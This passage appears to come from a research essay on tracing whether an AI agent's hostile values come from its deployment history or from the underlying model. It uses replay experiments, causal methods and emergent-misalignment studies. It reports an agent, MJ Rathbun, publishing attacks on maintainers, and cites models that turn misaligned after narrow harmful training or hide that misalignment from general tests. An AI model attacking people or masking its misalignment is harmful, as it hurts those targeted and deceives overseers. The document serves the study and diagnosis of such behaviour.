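Full replay doesn't always show the larger effect. If the angry reply would have come anyway in half of the replays, perhaps because that maintainer is often angry, removing the early exchange would lower the score by only 2 on average. Later events can also undo early damage. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra false scores for past attempts at two kinds of work. In a bug-fixing task, its first choice differed from that of agents with true scores 60% of the time, but its final choice differed only 17% of the time. In a task where it planned its own experiments, however, it ran three new ones and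 still ended with a quality score of 0.36, compared with 0.62 for agents with true scores. The false scores had influenced which experiments it ran, and so what it could learn.

Retraining has the same problem. Cursor's coding model learns from its users in cycles of about five hours, so the users in each cycle react to a model that earlier users helped shape. Suppose a developer removes one of Monday's conversations and repeats the week's training on the remaining records. Tuesday's records still contain responses from a model that had learned from the removed conversation, so the test misses any effect the conversation had by changing Tuesday's interactions.

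*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) formally studies models whose behaviour shapes their later training data. Most attribution methods assume that the training data don't depend on the model. The paper shows that when they do, replaying the training updates is in general not enough to determine an example's effect. Logged data can be enough only under further restrictions on how the system works.

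### Can simulated users take part in the replay?

A full replay needs someone to answer the agent's new messages, and the original people can't respond as they would have then because they already know what happened the first time. Researchers often have a language model play the user instead, as Xiao and colleagues did to produce the follow-up questions in their experiment. The results then depend on whether the model reacts as people would.

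Two studies have compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 451 people with 31 language models acting as users. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which raised the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction.

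In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least realistic when they represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

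A replay compares two versions of a history, so an error that affects both equally will cancel out, but excessive politeness in simulated users won't, because it changes how they react to the agent's behaviour. Real maintainers might answer a hostile message with anger, which makes the agent more hostile. If simulated maintainers stay pleasant, this escalation never starts, and the replay will understate the total effect of whatever first made the agent hostile.

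Investigators can test the simulated users by replaying the unedited history. If the real agent became hostile in most of its deployments but rarely does so with simulated users, the simulation is missing something important. Investigators can also keep the real replies until the agent's messages differ in a way that matters, and simulate only from that point. Using several models as the user would show how much the result depends on which model is used. A range of 9 points between models would be as large as many of the effects investigators want to measure.

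### Causes that unfold over time

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in studies of workers exposed to harmful substances over many years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, so early exposure can cause illness that reduces later exposure. James Robins developed the standard method for analyzing such cases in 1986.

Robins's method can be applied to logs from many similar agents. Suppose each agent has had a rude first exchange, and some have become hostile in tone. People are less likely to reply politely to a hostile agent. With invented numbers:

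| Agent's tone | Share of agents | Chance of a polite reply | Attack rate after a polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Calm | 40% | 80% | 10% |

The agents that received polite replies attacked 18% of the time. This underestimates how often all these agents would attack if everyone answered them politely, because most of the agents that received polite replies were calm. Comparing only agents with the same tone introduces a different error when the aim is to measure the effect of the rude exchange, because part of that effect was to change the agents' tone.

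Robins's solution, the g-formula, takes the attack rate for each tone and weights it by how common that tone is after the first exchange:

$$P(\text{attack if } e \text{ then } r) = \sum_s P(\text{attack} \mid e, s, r)\,P(s \mid e).$$

Here $e$ is the first exchange, $s$ is the agent's tone afterward, and $r$ is the later reply. The answer is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. Repeating the calculation for agents with a polite first exchange would show how much the rude one matters when later replies are the same.

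To find the total effect, an investigator must instead let the later replies vary as they naturally would, which requires knowing how likely each reply is after each kind of behaviour. A replay with simulated users does this calculation by running the interaction, with the agent supplying its own behaviour and the simulator supplying the replies. A developer with extensive logs can therefore check the simulator directly against real users, for example by measuring how often they answer a hostile message politely.

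The method needs every kind of reply to occur sometimes after every kind of behaviour. If nobody ever answers a hostile agent politely, investigators can't learn from logs what would happen if someone did. The method also needs a record of anything that influences both the replies and the agent's later actions. Investigators can record more than doctors can, because they can save an agent's entire memory and context at each step, but they have no such record of the people it talks to. A maintainer who is rude in two exchanges may have been provoked by the agent or may be rude to everyone, and investigators can't tell which from a single history like MJ Rathbun's.

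## Does finding the responsible input show that deployment created the value?

Suppose replays show that the agent MJ Rathbun attacks maintainers far more often with the line "Don't stand down" in its character file than without it. Then the line is a cause of the attacks, but it may only have triggered a hostility that the model had before anyone deployed it. Similarly, striking a match starts a fire only if there is oxygen. Taking away either the strike or the oxygen prevents the fire, so removing one at a time shows that both made a difference, but not what each contributed.

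### A switch or a dial?

The philosopher James Woodward proposed causal specificity as one way to tell such causes apart. *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) explains the idea with Woodward's example of a radio. The power switch and the tuning dial both affect what a listener hears. The dial is the more specific cause because its different positions bring in different stations, while the switch only turns the radio on or off.

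An investigator can ask the same thing about an agent's memories. If notes about thrift make the agent cut costs, notes about impatience make it skip checks, and notes about conflict make it attack people, then the notes supply the content of its new values. If all three kinds of note make it attack people, the model probably had the hostility already.

| Memory | If memories supply the content | If memories release one tendency |
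|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Behaves as usual | Behaves as usual |
| Thrift | Cuts costs | Attacks |
| Impatience | Skips checks | Attacks |
| Conflict | Attacks | Attacks |

Bourrat describes a measure of this kind of influence called mutual information. Write $M$ for the memory, which the investigator picks at random, and $B$ for the behaviour. Then

$$I(M;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid M),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With the four memories equally likely, the middle column gives 2 bits and the right-hand column 0.81. Without the neutral memory, the right-hand column gives zero, because it then makes no difference which memory the agent has.

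The result depends on how many alternatives the investigator tries. Suppose a radio is on half the time and its dial has eight equally likely stations. The mutual information with the sound is 1.5 bits for the dial and 1 bit for the on/off switch. With only two stations, the dial's falls to 0.5 bits and the switch's stays at 1 bit. An investigator who tries only two or three similar memories could therefore mistake a memory that selects among many behaviors, like the dial, for one that only turns a behavior on or off, like the switch.

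Dabas and colleagues come closest to running this test. The memories in their benchmark reflect five traits, each paired with its own kind of bad tool setting. For example, impatience is paired with skipped validation, thrift with cheaper service tiers, and risk tolerance with weaker security. The memories shifted the settings in the expected direction for all five traits. But Dabas and colleagues tested each trait's memories only on tasks designed for that trait, so the benchmark would not reveal whether memories of thrift, for instance, also led the agent to skip validation.

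Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, Llama-3.3-70B. For each trait, they found the direction that separates an explicit instruction to have the trait from an instruction to have the opposite one. Biased memories moved the activations along that direction, and neutral memories moved them much less. Pushing the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A memory about skimming novels therefore works partly like an instruction to be hasty. The memory determined which trait appeared, but the model could already act on that trait when told to.

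### New in the agent, old in the model

There is a good case that deployment created the value. Before its weeks of use, the agent didn't attack anyone, and other agents built on the same model but with different histories still don't. The model would always have responded to this history in this way, but that doesn't mean it already held the value, just as a woman who could always have learned French didn't know it until she learned it. If every response to every possible text counted as a value the model already held, every model would hold every value, since a capable model can write as a saint, a thief or a pirate if the context calls for it.

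There is an equally good case that deployment created nothing. Training fixed how the model responds to every possible context, and the agent's history only determined which of those responses people saw. The developer could have pasted the same notes into the model on the day of its release and observed the same attack rate. The model already had the disposition, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this view, a developer who talks about drift is describing a defect that was present at release as one that developed later.

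For an agent with fixed weights, both accounts can be true. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $m$ for the memory and $x$ for the situation. The chance of an attack is

$$p_\theta(\text{attack} \mid m, x).$$

Training sets $\theta$, which determines the chance of an attack for every possible $m$ and $x$. Deployment changes only the memory, from $m_0$ to $m_1$. The agent consists of the model and its memory, so this changes the agent's disposition but not the model's.

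The remaining question is how easily the behaviour appears. Suppose an investigator gives each of 100 fresh copies of the model a different, ordinary work history, then has a maintainer reject their code. If 40 of the copies turn hostile, it is useful to call the hostility latent. If none do, and only one carefully written page produces hostility, then it comes mostly from the page. Many cases will fall between these two.

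This also affects who is responsible. We can reasonably expect a developer to test how a model reacts to ordinary rejection, but not how it reacts to every page of text that someone might write. The operator chose what went into the agent's files and whether to supervise what the agent added. If a mild line about standing firm is enough to produce a published attack, much of the responsibility shifts to the developer, because few operators would foresee it. Shambaugh's remark about how tame the character file was is some evidence that this is what happened. An operator who writes detailed instructions for humiliating people can't claim that an attack was hard to foresee.

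Deleting the note and everything the agent derived from it repairs this agent whether the note supplied the hostility or brought out hostility the model already had. A successful deletion is therefore no evidence that the note supplied it. If many ordinary histories bring out the hostility, the agent will probably write another such note within weeks, and the lasting repair is to retrain the model. If only one unusual text produces it, keeping that text out of the agent's files is enough.

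If a model adopts whatever values its memories contain, the content of each new value comes from the memories, but the model's readiness to adopt it comes from training. Deleting bad notes one by one would leave that weakness in place.

### Emergent misalignment

When a developer retrains a model on its conversations, the weights also change, so the model itself can acquire a new disposition. Researchers can then ask whether the model already had the tendency before retraining. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

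Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when a model they trained on insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They found that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, as reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, dangerous sports tips and even unpopular tastes in art and music. Since these unrelated inputs have such similar results, they seem to trigger the same existing mechanism in the model.

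Nadaf looked for the switch in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of its author as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the author as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main differences were similar in four unrelated subject areas. Nadaf then removed that part of the activations during harmful training, or added it to the untouched model:

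| Training | Change to the activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | None | 27.7% |
| Bad advice | Persona part removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Bad advice | Random part with as many dimensions removed | 27.5% |
| None | Persona part added | up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the harmful training used something already in the model, but weaker evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave. The untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and adding a large vector to its activations changes it much more than most conversations could. With the persona part removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Nadaf accepts that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character.

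Nadaf's own training runs on insecure code also did not reproduce the contrast that made the original result striking. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

Nadaf's model had already been through alignment training, so the structure could have come from that stage or from pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They could extract a direction for "evil" after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding this early direction to the finished model made its answers more evil, although the direction continued to change during pretraining. In this model, at least, the representation formed before alignment training. But having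 a representation of evil is little evidence of how the model itself will act, because a model needs one to follow a novel with a villain.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar structures in four open models. Strengthening one internal feature of Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features did almost nothing. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did, so the form or wording of the examples mattered as well as the subject.

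Changing what a model reads in pretraining is a more direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much discussion of AI behaving well or badly the models saw. It reports that models from all four versions became misaligned after narrow harmful training, including those with filtered data. Stories about bad AI don't seem to be necessary for this misalignment, but the models could still have learned it from stories about bad people.

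Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained small models from scratch on an invented language so that they could control all the training data. Each task had two valid answers, one of which the researchers arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They taught the models to give the aligned answer on every task, then trained them for eight steps on the misaligned answer to one task. When that task was hard, the rate of misaligned answers on other tasks rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. When it was easy, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. Earlier exposure can therefore help misalignment spread. Because every model saw misaligned answers in pretraining, the experiment can't show whether the eight steps would have produced misalignment without that exposure.

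### Evidence against a single evil switch

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training examples. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance by turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

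They also found no single direction behind the behaviour. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction produced by insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that any bad data switches on one general evil persona, but they don't show that the harmful tendencies were absent before the training. A model could already have several such tendencies, each appearing most readily on prompts that resemble the data that released it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) mentions two other explanations, that harmful training makes a model forget its safety training or that it releases harmful capabilities the weights already held. Both of these also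 imply that something harmful was in the model before the harmful training.

Other work shows that harmful training does more than select a character the model already had. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The harmful training had changed how the model played many characters, although some of the change came from training of any kind. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that six harmful datasets produced two kinds of model. Both behaved harmfully, but one described itself as misaligned and the other as aligned.

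The examples themselves also matter. Kowal and colleagues found that removing the most influential ones weakens the effect, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this. Pretraining therefore probably gives a model representations of harmful characters, while the later training data largely determine how strongly it acts on them and in which situations.

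This answer may not apply to an agent whose memories changed while its weights stayed fixed. Li and colleagues also made models misbehave by telling them to be evil or by putting eight evil answers in their context. Neither method reproduced the pattern they found after training, in which harm was greatest on prompts close to the training data. With the eight answers in context, the average correlation had the opposite sign.

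### Tests that replay allows

The simplest test is to place the suspect memory in a fresh copy of the agent, with the same weights and no other history. If the fresh copy attacks as often as the original agent, the memory and the model are enough to produce the attacks without the rest of the history. If it rarely attacks, the memory's effect depended on other notes. In MJ Rathbun's case, an investigator would have to try each model the operator had used, because "Don't stand down" might be harmless with one and produce attacks with another.

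A fresh copy given the memory will attack regardless of whether the memory supplied the hostility or only released it. To tell which happened, the investigator has to vary the memory's content while keeping its length and style the same. For example, the investigator could replace "Don't stand down" with short commands to be generous, to save money, to work quickly or to name files consistently. For each replacement, the investigator would count attacks, gifts of credit to others, cheap choices and skipped checks. Counting only attacks would miss the matching changes in other behaviors that indicate a dial.

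Even if several commands produce attacks, they may share something the investigator overlooked. For example, commands to save money and to work quickly might both suggest an agent that cuts corners. The case for a latent tendency is stronger when the memories that trigger attacks are more varied and more ordinary. It would be strongest if neutral memories also triggered attacks, since the content of the memory would then hardly matter.

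Next, the investigator can probe values that the memory doesn't cover. An agent that has learned to argue with maintainers may still be honest with users and careful with passwords. If it also starts to lie and ignore security rules, the memory has brought out behavior well beyond its own content. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more easily to new subjects within the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to new tasks on the same subject. An investigator who tests only code reviews could therefore miss a change that appears when the agent writes emails. The probes should test the agent's behavior rather than its descriptions of its values, because some models that Weckauff and colleagues trained described themselves as aligned while behaving harmfully.

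The last test is to remove the memory after the agent has summarised it. If the attacks continue, the summaries or other notes are now enough to sustain them. This shows that the value no longer depends on the original memory, but it doesn't show that the memory created the value.

If a developer has also trained the model on the agent's conversations, the investigator should compare the old and new weights with an empty memory. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the old model attacks in 2% of replays and the new one in 20%. That increase of 18 percentage points is a change in the model itself. Repeating the training with neutral conversations in place of the hostile ones would show whether the hostile content was responsible. Repeating it with conversations that display other faults, such as carelessness or flattery, would show whether the model picks up the particular fault it is trained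 on or becomes hostile regardless.

A low attack rate on general questions does not prove that a later repair worked. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing harmless data into the training set, or training on harmless data afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the harmful training. Tests of MJ Rathbun's model should therefore include rejected code, combative character files and the other circumstances of the original attack.

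Such a change may also be easier to prevent than to remove. When Nadaf removed the persona part from a model that had already learned from bad advice, only about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed. A developer who kept the checkpoint from before the retraining can return to it, which removes whatever the training added but not any tendency the model already had.
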